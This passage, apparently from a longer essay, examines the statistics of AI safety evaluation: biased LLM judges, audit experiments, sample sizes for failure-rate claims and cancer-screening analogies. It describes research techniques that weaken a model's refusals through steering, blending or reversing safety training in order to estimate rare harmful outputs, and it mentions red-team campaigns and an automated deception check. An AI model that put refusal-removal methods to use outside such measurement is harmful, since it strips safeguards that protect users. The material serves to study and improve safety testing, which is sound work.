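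### When the judge treats two models differently

Random error shrinks as the test grows, but an LLM judge can add an error that stays the same size. Schultzberg considers a judge that passes 90% of good replies (its sensitivity) and fails 95% of bad ones (its specificity). Suppose 63% of the old version's replies are good and 65% of the new version's are, a real gain of 2.0 points.

For the old version, the judge passes 90% of the good replies and 5% of the bad ones, which is 58.55% of all replies. If it were equally accurate on the new version, it would pass 60.25%, and the company would see a gain of 1.7 points. A judge that is equally accurate on every version shrinks every gain by the same proportion, so the R² across changes stays the same.

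Now suppose the judge is worse at recognising good replies in the new version's style, and passes 87% of them instead of 90%. It passes 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30% of the new version's replies, so a real gain of 2.0 points looks like a loss of 0.25 points. A larger test would bring the estimate closer to −0.25 and make the company more confident in the wrong answer. Judges may well have this kind of bias, because researchers have found that language models recognise and favour text they wrote themselves.

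To correct the error, the company must estimate the judge's accuracy on each version by having human reviewers label a sample of replies from both. If it knows only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity each differ by at most three points between the versions, then when the apparent loss is 0.25, the true effect could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

A safety test can go wrong in the same way. In a hypothetical example, two models each give unsafe replies to 4% of prompts, but the newer one words them more mildly. A judge that catches 90% of the older model's unsafe replies and 60% of the newer one's would measure failure rates of 3.6% and 2.4%, an apparent fall of a third. Yu and colleagues found 77% agreement between their judge and an expert, but that overall figure does not show whether the judge errs equally often on two models.

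### A test on 183 headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on the Upworthy Research Archive, a public record of 32,487 experiments in which a media site randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. He took an exploratory portion of 4,873 experiments and dropped those that too few readers saw, as well as 1,050 from a period when the randomisation had failed. He kept one comparison from each remaining experiment, which left 183 comparisons. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, five times per headline on a scale from 0 to 100. The live outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

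Both measurements were fairly precise, so measurement error would have lowered R² by only about a third. After correcting for that error, R² was still just 0.023. The rule required a gain of 134 points to release a change at 10% risk, but the scale's maximum is 100, so none of the 183 changes qualified and all of them went to an A/B test.

The judge scored headlines for clarity and gave higher scores to those that gave away the point, while readers may click on a headline because it holds something back. The weak result is therefore little evidence of how well an evaluation aimed at the live outcome would do. Neither clarity nor clicks is a measure of harm, and the changes were to headlines rather than to an AI model. Schultzberg also split the headline comparisons into ten classes by the feature that changed, such as a word or phrase that only one headline had. Each class held only 9 to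 27 comparisons, and none showed a relationship distinguishable from zero.

Evidence from other products is mixed. In *A/B Agent* (2026), a language model rated proposed product strategies before the company tested them on users. Its overall ratings had a correlation of 0.668 with the live results (R² of about 0.45), and its correctness ratings had a correlation of 0.742 (R² of about 0.55). Unlike benchmark scores, these ratings were based on the proposal rather than on the changed system's behavior.

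A closer parallel to a model release comes from GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares five offline benchmarks with live results for 20 candidate models that each went through a full A/B test. One benchmark's association with a live result changed sign between the two phases of the project. The developers use the comparison to form hypotheses about particular outcomes, and do not claim that the benchmarks can rank models by live performance.

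### Drift that nobody sees

Suppose the company's data are good and it adopts the release rule. It then runs A/B tests only on changes that score between about −3 and +3 points. It no longer measures how users are affected by the changes it releases based on score alone, even though the rule is meant to keep those releases safe. If developers start raising scores in ways that don't help users, the results of the remaining A/B tests may barely change.

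Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period on, gains above two points on the score start to reduce the benefit to users. The company still releases about 19 changes a period, but the share that fail to help rises from about 6% to 31%, or roughly six changes a period. A statistical monitor on the changes still in A/B tests detects the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

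His remedy is the audit experiment, in which the company runs A/B tests on a random fraction of the changes it would otherwise release untested. Because the selection is random, the audited changes represent all the releases of that kind. In the example, audited releases should improve the outcome by 0.38 points on average, and the company returns to testing everything if they persistently fall short. When the company audited 40% of releases, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after it began. Harmful releases after the break fell from 59 to 23 per run. The company doesn't have to delay a release for the audit, since it can keep a small share of users on the old version while everyone else gets the new one.

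An AI developer that releases models based on their safety scores, without a randomised comparison of harm, doesn't collect the data needed to audit its safety tests. To get these data, it would have to keep a random group of users on the older model for a while and record what happens to them and to users of the new model. The comparison would expose the users kept on the older model to some extra risk if the new model is safer.

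### Proxies that held up, and why

In economics, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early results into a single prediction of a later one. They fit a model that predicts the later outcome from early results and personal background, using people whose later outcome is known. They then apply the model to an experiment that has only early results so far and compare the average predicted outcome for treated and untreated participants.

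This gives the right answer under three assumptions. Assignment to treatment must be random, or as good as random given what researchers know about the participants. The early results must capture the treatment's full effect, which is Prentice's condition again. They must also predict the later outcome in the same way in both groups of people.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California in the late 1980s. In Riverside, researchers randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group. Over nine years the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set this result aside, fitted their model to 13,725 people in three other parts of the state, and used it to predict the Riverside effect from the first six quarters alone. The prediction was 6.1 points. If they had assumed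 that the effect over those six quarters would last, they would have estimated 11.7 points, which is too high because the programme's benefit faded with time.

With only one quarter of data, the index predicted 1.1 points. Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough and one was not because other researchers had followed the participants for nine years. They also found that the link between early and later results differed detectably between Riverside and the other areas, but only by about one percentage point of employment. They recommend building a "library" of indices tested against long-term results in many programmes.

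Full capture is the hardest assumption to defend. According to *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026), it fails if the treatment also works in a way that the early results don't reflect, as the heart drugs probably did. An unmeasured common cause, such as how much free time people have, is also a problem. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that an index that ignores such a cause overstates the long-term effect.

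In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) checked a proxy against measured outcomes in 200 A/B tests of Netflix's recommendation algorithms, covering 1,098 altered versions. They used the first 14 days of data to predict each version's effect over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the measured effect. The predicted and measured effects led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, though much of this agreement came from the large majority of versions that had no clear effect. Of the versions that looked good enough to launch after two weeks, 79% still did after two months. Two weeks of data were enough to identify 65% of the versions worth launching on the two-month results, and relying on them would not have led Netflix to launch any version that significantly harmed the metric.

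Zhang and colleagues argue that the time saved is worth the missed improvements, since a company would make up for them by running about 53% more experiments. But their proxy had a large advantage because it was the same measure as the outcome, taken earlier. The equivalent for safety would be to predict injuries over two months from injuries in the first two weeks, whereas a benchmark score is much less similar to the outcome it has to predict.

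Sigerson and colleagues report on a workshop where 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities discussed such proxies. Most thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions, and they found it hard to improve on an early measurement of the outcome itself. They also agreed that a proxy works well only among experiments of the same kind. One participant gave the example of a platform that finds that people who are active after seven days are also active after 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. The notifications raise activity on the seventh day, but that activity no longer predicts activity after 60 days as well as it did.

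One of the exceptions involved a safeguard. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the feed's quality filters, mainly those against clickbait and pages that exist to show advertising. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Judged on the first month alone, removing the filters would have looked good for the business.

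### What a safety version would need

Validating a safety benchmark this way would require data on many changes to AI models or their safeguards. For each change, the data would need to include the effect on the benchmark and the effect on measured harm among users randomly assigned the old or new version. A limited search of research preprints found no such dataset, though companies may hold unpublished data. The Copilot comparison has the right form, but its outcomes are product metrics. OpenAI has compared its evaluations with failure rates in production traffic, which are closer to harm but still measure the model's behavior rather than the resulting harm. The copyright estimate by Yu and colleagues cannot test whether benchmark gains predict less harm, because it assumes that harm falls in proportion to the failure rate.

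The small number of past model changes limits this test. In Schultzberg's example, even 200 changes gave imprecise answers when the noise was high. Estimates of a change's effect on harm would probably be noisier than those in his example, because harm is rarer than an unsolved support ticket. A developer that releases a few models a year would take decades to reach 200 changes, unless it also counted smaller ones such as new filters, system prompts and rounds of training.

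But pooling different kinds of change can create a misleading correlation. Suppose that new models tend to improve both the benchmark score and the outcome, while prompt edits tend to worsen both a little. The score and the outcome would then be correlated across all the changes, even if they were uncorrelated within each group. In one of Schultzberg's constructed cases, two groups that each have an R² of zero have a combined R² of 0.81. He regards comparisons between whole models of very different ability as the extreme form of this mistake. The same objection would apply to a comparison showing that successive generations of a chatbot have better safety scores and fewer reported injuries.

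The benchmark also has to leave room for model changes to have different effects on scores. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) finds that the average model passes between 92% and 94% of the time on three sets of prompts in HELM Safety, a public collection of safety benchmarks. Almost every model passes almost every item in these sets. If that keeps the effects of successive changes small, random error obscures them. In Schultzberg's example, cutting the spread of true score effects from two points to one, with the same error, would lower the first fraction in the noise formula from 0.8 to 0.5.

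Developers don't knowingly release models that do badly on their safety tests, so the record would lack most of the changes that lowered the score. This selection can unexpectedly inflate the estimate of how well scores predict outcomes. In one of Schultzberg's examples, only changes with at least an average score gain enter the record, and the remaining spread in scores is so narrow that subtracting the error gives a negative number. The usual correction then gives an R² of 1, when the true value is 0.6. A developer can correct for the selection if it knows exactly what rule it followed, but release decisions that depend partly on judgement are hard to express as a rule. Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar gap at online platforms, where teams end clearly bad experiments early and so have less evidence about how well a proxy predicts damage.

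*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a benchmark gives the two models being compared the same prompts, while in live use each model influences what people ask next. A more helpful model may draw users into riskier requests, so that safety incidents rise even though it fails less often on the fixed prompts. An A/B test would count those incidents, which is a large advantage over any fixed set of prompts. It would be worse at measuring harm to people outside the experiment, such as the victims of a cyberattack that a user planned with the model's help, and it would almost never catch a very rare disaster. The most promising place to start is probably harm that is fairly common and affects the users themselves, such as harm from bad medical advice. Developers could learn something without testing hundreds of changes. The workshop participants agreed that a few long experiments are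 enough to check how well an existing proxy predicts outcomes, even if they are too few to build a new one.

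## How many test prompts a claim about a failure rate needs

A benchmark gain can predict less harm only if the gain is real. If a model fails on three prompts out of 500 and its predecessor failed on six, the new model may be safer, or the difference may be due to chance. The number of prompts a developer needs to distinguish the two depends mainly on how rare the failure is.

### What a clean result shows

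Suppose a model fails on none of *n* independent prompts. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996, rounded up. In 1983, Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" for doctors, who face the same problem when a small trial records no side effects.

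AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that refuses them all could still fail on about 0.58% of similar requests, or 5,800 per million. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but this result alone isn't enough to show that.

Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* how often an unsafe model would pass a safety test. A model with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would get through AdvBench without a failure 59.4% of the time. On StrongREJECT, a similar set of 313 prompts, it would do so 73.1% of the time. A test needs about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%, which is more than any of the eight suites she examined contains. At a failure rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. Kaur works for APIsec, a security vendor, and her paper is a preprint, but readers can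 check most of these figures by hand.

### Comparing two models

A developer who announces an improvement is comparing two rates, which takes many more prompts. Let the old model fail at rate *p*₁ and the new one at rate *p*₂, with *n* prompts for each. The measured difference varies around the true one with a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

A one-sided test at the 5% level counts the difference as an improvement if it exceeds 1.645 standard errors. For the developer to have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference must lie another 0.842 standard errors above it. Setting *p*₁ − *p*₂ equal to 2.487 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

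$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 6.18 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or 3,679 prompts per model, which matches Kaur's figure. A two-sided test, which also allows for the new model being worse, takes 4,670 per model.

None of the eight suites is this large. Kaur simulated the comparison 8,000 times for each suite and found that statistical power, the probability of detecting the halving, ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%. It was 22.6% for AdvBench and 18.7% for HarmBench, which has 400 prompts. She assumed the same failure rates for every suite, so the differences reflect only the number of prompts. The smallest suite, XSTest, uses 250 safe prompts to find needless refusals, and the largest, SafetyBench, asks 2,100 multiple-choice questions about safety, so neither measures harmful replies.

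A developer with 520 prompts would expect about five failures from the old model and three from the new one. The test would miss this improvement about three times in four. When the test did detect the improvement, it would overstate its size, because the true fall is 0.5 percentage points, and with so few prompts only a measured fall of about 0.9 points or more is statistically significant.

Large gains are much easier to detect. OpenAI reported that the success rate of prompt injections fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, and detecting a drop of that size would take about 200 attacks per model. Detecting a drop from 1% to 0.9% would take about 116,000 prompts per model. Changes in total harm are often that small.

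The formula assumes that each model gets its own random prompts. Developers usually give both models the same prompts, which reduces the number needed if the models tend to fail on the same ones. In the best case, where the new model fails only on prompts that the old one also failed, roughly 1,300 prompts are enough to detect the fall from 1% to 0.5%.

| Failure rate | Prompts without a failure needed to rule it out (95% confidence) | Prompts per model needed to detect a halving (80% power) |
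|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 3,679 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 37,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 371,000 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 3.7 million |

Both numbers grow about tenfold each time the failure becomes ten times rarer. Zero failures on AdvBench therefore supports the claim that a model fails on less than 1% of such prompts, but the test is far too small to show that a 1% failure rate has halved.

### Failures too rare for a benchmark

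Kaur also derives a boundary between failure rates for which a clean benchmark can provide useful evidence and rates for which it can't. She compares two hypotheses, that the true failure rate is *p*, which is too high, or that it is an acceptable fraction *r* of that. A clean result is less likely under the higher rate, by a factor of

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n \approx e^{-np(1-r)}$$

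Someone who sees a clean result should multiply their odds on the higher rate by Λ. Suppose they want Λ to be no larger than some threshold τ, and can afford at most *N* prompts. They can achieve this only if the failure rate is above

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N(1-r)}$$

Kaur sets both *r* and τ to 0.5, so the acceptable rate is half the high rate and a clean result must at least halve the odds. With a limit of 100,000 prompts, the boundary is 0.693 / 50,000, or about 1.4 failures per 100,000 prompts.

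A failure rate of 1% is well above the boundary. It takes 138 prompts without a failure to halve the odds of the higher rate. AdvBench's 520 prompts, all without a failure, would cut those odds about fourteenfold, so someone who started at 50% would put the chance of the higher rate at 7%. A failure rate of one in 100,000 is below the boundary, because halving the odds would take 138,629 prompts. After 100,000 prompts without a failure, someone who started at 50% would still put the chance at 38%.

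Halving the odds is a lenient standard. Kaur suggests deriving τ from how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, a clean result has to cut the odds a hundredfold. This takes 915 prompts at a failure rate of 1% and 92,097 at one in 10,000. This stricter standard also moves the boundary to about nine in 100,000.

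The limit of 100,000 prompts is also an assumption, and developers can exceed it if software writes the prompts and scores the replies. In 2024, OpenAI used an automated monitor to check its o1 model for deception on 100,000 synthetic prompts, according to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026). The practical limit is much lower for tests that need experts to read the replies or agents to work for hours.

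Kaur uses the formula partly to defend benchmarks against critics who consider them close to worthless. If a type of failure has a base rate of 1%, a clean run on AdvBench supports a more than tenfold shift towards safety, which she regards as a stronger claim than any in current system cards. She adds that a clean run is 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with exactly one failure. This comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because a model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in AdvBench's 520 prompts, so exactly one failure would also be evidence for the lower rate. At a base rate of one in 1,000, exactly one failure is evidence for the higher rate, and stronger evidence than a clean run provides for the lower one.

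Better attacks can move a category across the boundary with less testing than adding prompts would take. Suppose a red team (a group that tries to defeat a model's safeguards) succeeds in 90% of its campaigns against unsafe models and 10% of those against acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Getting the same reduction from a fixed set of prompts with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure. But if the team also defeats acceptable models 85% of the time, a failed campaign cuts the odds by only a third. These success rates are invented, and Kaur notes that developers almost never report how often their red teams succeed against a model known to be unsafe. She also warns against counting each message in a campaign as a separate trial, since an attacker builds each attempt on the last.

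### Related prompts and repeated samples

The formulas so far assume independent prompts. In practice, test writers often fill in templates or reword the same request several times, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Evan Miller brought such statistical concerns to language model testing in 2024 with *Adding error bars to evals*. For safety tests, Kaur uses the standard correction from survey research, which replaces the number of prompts with an effective sample size:

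$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they would provide as much information as about 274 independent prompts, and the upper bound after a test with no failures would rise from 0.58% to about 1.1%. With families of 25 and the same correlation, they would be equivalent to about 153 independent prompts, and the bound would be about 2%. These bounds are approximate, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that represents the families directly.

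The correlation has to be estimated from data, because rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, would give a harmful reply was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. A developer who tests only one wording of each request may badly misjudge how the model handles that request in general.

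A similar problem arises when testers collect several replies to each prompt, as they often do because language models choose their words partly at random. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts, with five replies each, and reported that four prompts had drawn a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. The share of harmful replies would better describe what users receive, but Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful.

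Those 1,640 replies hold less information than replies to 1,640 different prompts. If the correlation between replies to the same prompt were 0.5, they would hold about as much information as 547 independent replies. At that correlation, even unlimited replies to the same 328 prompts could not raise the effective sample size above 656, so going further would require new prompts. In a preliminary review of nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the documents included the correlations needed to interpret the figures.

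### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Some uses need failure rates far below what these tests can measure. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) contrast a model that is right 99.9% of the time, and so fails 1,000 times per million, with one that is right 99.999% of the time and fails 10 times per million. They point out that estimating such rare failures precisely by ordinary sampling takes too many replies to be practical.

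Even a prompt that looks safe can have a small failure rate. Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they randomly sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

To measure such rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to weaken its tendency to refuse, a technique called steering, and collect replies from this less safe version. They then give each harmful reply a weight, equal to its probability under the original model, *p*, divided by its probability under the steered one, *q*:

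$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where *k* is the number of replies and *h* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the original model gives a particular harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the steered model gives it half the time. Out of 500 steered replies about 250 are harmful, each with a weight of 0.0002, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 replies from the original model, a tester would most likely see no failures at all.

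Angell and colleagues report that their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates, and that 500 replies were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the steered model must produce the same kinds of failure as the original. Like ordinary counting, it also depends on the LLM judge. If a judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000, a true failure rate of one in 10,000 will look about eleven times as high in an ordinary count. The tests used small, fixed sets of single-turn prompts and did not include reasoning models.

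Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend a model with a version of it whose refusals have been disabled. They measure how often several blends comply with a harmful request, plot the logarithm of that rate against the proportions of the blend, and extend the line to predict the original model's rate. The thirtyfold saving in samples applies to sorting requests into those that Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts and those it never complied with. It does not mean the method can estimate a failure rate to a given precision with a thirtieth of the samples.

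A commenter on their post described how the line could give too low an estimate. Suppose the original model calls a user a "buffoon" ten times per million replies and a "numbskull" once per million, while the less safe version uses only "numbskull". The blends would show "numbskull" becoming more common, and the line would predict one insult per million replies for the original model, when the true rate is eleven.

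Reichherzer and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2026, use a model's own safety training to amplify its failures. They compare the probability of each possible next word, or part of a word, before and after training, and push the model back in the direction it came from until failures are common:

$$\log p_\alpha = \log p_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,(\log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}}) - \text{constant}$$

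Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, 0 gives the earlier one, and positive values make the failure more common. In their main example, Qwen3-8B had to complete a line of code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. They typically saw no failures in 2,000 samples from each model, so they could not tell whether training had helped. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 samples failed. They used the probabilities of those 124 failures to calculate how steeply the failure rate changes with α, then used that slope to estimate the failure rate of both models.

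In 37 of 41 test cases, Reichherzer and colleagues' estimates were within a factor of three of a direct count, for failure rates down to about one in 100,000. Each estimate used about 1,000 scored samples plus a less demanding scan of unscored ones, while direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of scored samples. The method needs word probabilities from the model before and after training, and it assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a nearly straight line. They tested it only on Qwen3-8B and short pieces of code.

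They also found cases of the problem the commenter had described. In one programming task, none of the original model's failures appeared among the amplified samples. Importance sampling underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 77, while the slope method overestimated it by about 30%. On another task, the slope method underestimated the rate by a factor of about eight. An estimate that may be off by a factor of three can distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000, but is usually too rough to show that a new model has halved the rate.

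Developers may also want to know about the riskiest requests a model will meet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability *p* that each test request draws a particular harmful output, and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score, *S*, falls in a nearly straight line:

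$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to ψₙ, the score that one request in *n* should exceed. They used 900 test requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low.

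The forecast assumes that test and live requests come from the same distribution and that the line stays straight far beyond the data. The test also has to include the riskiest kinds of request. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, checked the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, and about 60 times too low in one case they chose to show a large error. In their example, a prompt occurs once in a hundred million requests. A test with a million requests would probably not include it, but it would turn up about 100 times in ten billion live requests.

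Adding more test prompts can't correct for an unrepresentative test, because a confidence interval applies only to requests drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Kaur found that the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench resemble one another more than three times as closely as they resemble ordinary chatbot queries. Suppose 4% of live requests are in a language that the test leaves out, and the model gives unsafe replies to half of them. If a million test prompts produced no unsafe replies, the upper bound on the failure rate would be three per million, but the rate in live use would be at least 2%, or 20,000 per million.

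## How large a study must be to detect a small change in total harm

Even when a model fails less often both on a test and in live use, the improvement can be hard to detect in a count of all the harm it causes. A developer could look for it by running an A/B test of the old and new models and counting harmful events in each group. In an invented example, 10 in every 100,000 conversations with the old model lead to a harmful event, and one of those ten is in the category the new model improves, such as bad advice on self-harm. The new model halves that category and changes nothing else, so the total falls from 10 to 9.5 per 100,000.

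For events this rare, the previous section's formula for comparing two models becomes simpler, because *p*(1 − *p*) is almost equal to *p*. With 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of conversations per arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.960 + 0.842)^2\,(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)}{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)^2}$$

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates of harmful events per conversation with the old and the new model. The squared term in the numerator is 7.85. A developer who counts only the targeted category needs 7.85 × 0.000015 / 0.000005², or 4.7 million conversations per arm. One who counts all harmful events needs 7.85 × 0.000195 / 0.000005², or 61 million.

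The new model prevents one event per 200,000 conversations, whether the study counts one category of harm or all of them. Counting the other categories adds only chance variation, so the study must be 13 times as large to detect the same effect, a problem statisticians call dilution.

In a study with 4.7 million conversations per arm, the developer would expect about 47 events in the targeted category with the old model and 24 with the new one. Total harmful events would be about 471 and 447. Chance typically moves the difference between the totals by about 30, so the study would detect the fall in total harm only 12% of the time, and 22% of the time the new model would appear to cause more harm than the old one.

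| Targeted category's share of all harmful events | Conversations per arm to detect a halving in the category | Conversations per arm to detect it in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 million | 2.2 million |
| 10% | 4.7 million | 61 million |
| 1% | 47 million | 6.3 billion |

If a category's share of total harm is ten times smaller, a study must be ten times larger to detect the same percentage change in that category, and about a hundred times larger to detect the resulting change in total harm.

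A large developer has enough traffic for some of these studies. OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. Even if each person held only one conversation a week, a service of that size would handle the 122 million conversations for the two arms in less than a day. A service with 100,000 conversations a day would need more than three years. For a large developer, finding out which conversations led to harm is harder than collecting enough of them.

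### When a few events cause most of the harm

So far every event counts the same, but total deployment harm weights each one by its severity, *S*. Over *n* conversations, the expected harm is *n*λE[*S*], where E[*S*] is the average severity. If events occur independently, the variance is *n*λE[*S*²], which depends on the average of the squared severities, also called the second moment. If both models have the same mix of mild and grave events, putting these into the formula gives

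$$n_{\text{weighted}} = n \times \frac{E[S^2]}{E[S]^2}$$

Suppose 99% of events have a severity of 1 and the other 1% have a severity of 100. The average severity is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, and the average squared severity is 0.99 × 1² + 0.01 × 100² = 100.99. Dividing 100.99 by 1.99² gives 25.5, so detecting the same 5% fall in severity-weighted harm takes about 25 times as many conversations, or 1.6 billion per arm. The most severe 1% of events account for about half of the harm and 99% of the variance.

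The new model may also change the mix of mild and severe events. If it prevents only mild ones, weighted harm falls by about half as much, and the number of conversations needed rises by another factor of about four, to more than 6 billion per arm.

Real severities can be more uneven than this. In the copyright example at the start, the average court award was about 13 times the median, assuming a lognormal curve. The multiplier for that curve is the square of this ratio, or about 170. The formula is also less reliable when severities are this uneven, because a few events can determine the result even in a very large study.

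### Deaths from one cancer and deaths from all causes

Doctors face the same problem when they evaluate cancer screening. Even the most common cancers cause only 3 to 4% of all deaths, as Heijnsdijk, Csanádi and colleagues (2019) explain in *All‐cause mortality versus cancer‐specific mortality as outcome in cancer screening trials*. If screening cuts deaths from one of them by 20%, deaths from all causes fall by at most 0.8%. Heijnsdijk and colleagues used computer models to simulate 10 million people for each of three cancers and estimate how large a trial would have to be to detect a fall in deaths from all causes.

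| Cancer | People per arm to detect fewer deaths from that cancer | People per arm to detect fewer deaths from all causes |
|---|---|---|
| Lung (heavy smokers only) | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Breast | 6,000 | More than 300,000 |
| Colorectal | 8,000 | 600,000 |

These are minimum sizes, and most of the trials would need more than a decade of follow-up. The lung trial can be the smallest because it enrols people at high risk. When Heijnsdijk and colleagues wrote, only one trial of screening for a single cancer had found a significant fall in deaths from all causes. It tested lung scans in about 53,000 heavy smokers.

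Longer follow-up does not always help, because everyone eventually dies. In the simulated lung trial, screening prevented 20 lung cancer deaths per 1,000 people over their lifetimes. The gap in deaths from all causes peaked at 10 per 1,000 after 15 years and then shrank to zero, even though those 1,000 people gained a total of 195 years of life. Counting events in a fixed period can similarly miss the benefit of a change that delays harm.

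The oncologist Vinay Prasad argues that trials should nevertheless be large enough to measure deaths from all causes. In *Powering cancer screening for overall mortality* (2013), he cites a class of anti-inflammatory drugs that suppress growths in the colon but increase deaths from heart disease. He argues that a preventive measure is not worth offering if it only replaces one cause of death with another.

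*Cancer screening has never been shown to "save lives"* (Prasad, Lenzer and Newman, 2016) describes a Minnesota trial that tested people's stools for blood every year. After 30 years, 128 per 10,000 people in the screened group had died of colon cancer, compared with 192 in the comparison group. Deaths from all causes were 7,111 per 10,000 in the screened group and 7,109 in the comparison group. The trial may have been too small to detect a fall in total deaths, or screening may have caused other deaths that offset the reduction in colon cancer deaths. A positive result can lead to an invasive procedure with complications, and heart attacks and suicides are more common in the year after a prostate cancer diagnosis.

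Prasad and colleagues cite an estimate, based on a colorectal cancer trial, that it would take 150,000 participants to detect a reduction in deaths from the cancer itself and 4.1 million to detect a reduction in deaths from all causes. They think trials on that scale would cost a billion dollars or more. They consider the expense worthwhile because offering lung scans to older Americans through Medicare, the public insurance programme, might cost over $6 billion a year.

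Stracci, Martinelli and colleagues (2024), in *About cancer screenings and saving lives*, defend the narrower outcome by comparing screening to seat belts. When people say that seat belts save lives, they mean that belts prevent deaths from road accidents, not from strokes. They would use deaths from all causes as a complementary check for bias, and only in studies large enough to measure them.

In *Noncancer-Related Mortality in Randomized Clinical Trials*, Lei, Deng and colleagues (2025) looked directly for deaths from other causes that might cancel out the cancer deaths prevented by screening. They combined 17 trials with 1.3 million participants and counted only deaths from causes other than the targeted cancer. Screening was associated with 0.2% more of these deaths (95% confidence interval from 0.5% fewer to 0.9% more). They conclude that where screening reduces deaths from the targeted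 cancer, it must be saving lives.

Their argument is strong for lung and breast cancer. A 20% cut in deaths from the targeted cancer would lower deaths from all causes by about 5.1% in the lung trials and 1.6% in the breast trials, much more than any increase within the interval. In the colorectal trials, the same cut would lower deaths from all causes by only 0.7%, while a 0.9% rise in deaths from other causes would raise them by almost 0.9%, more than cancelling the benefit. The pooled data make such an offset unlikely but do not exclude it. They also combine different tests, which may have different side effects. Heijnsdijk and colleagues cite more direct evidence for one colorectal test, an examination of the lower bowel with a flexible tube. In an analysis of four trials of this test with 458,000 participants, deaths from all causes fell by 2.5%.

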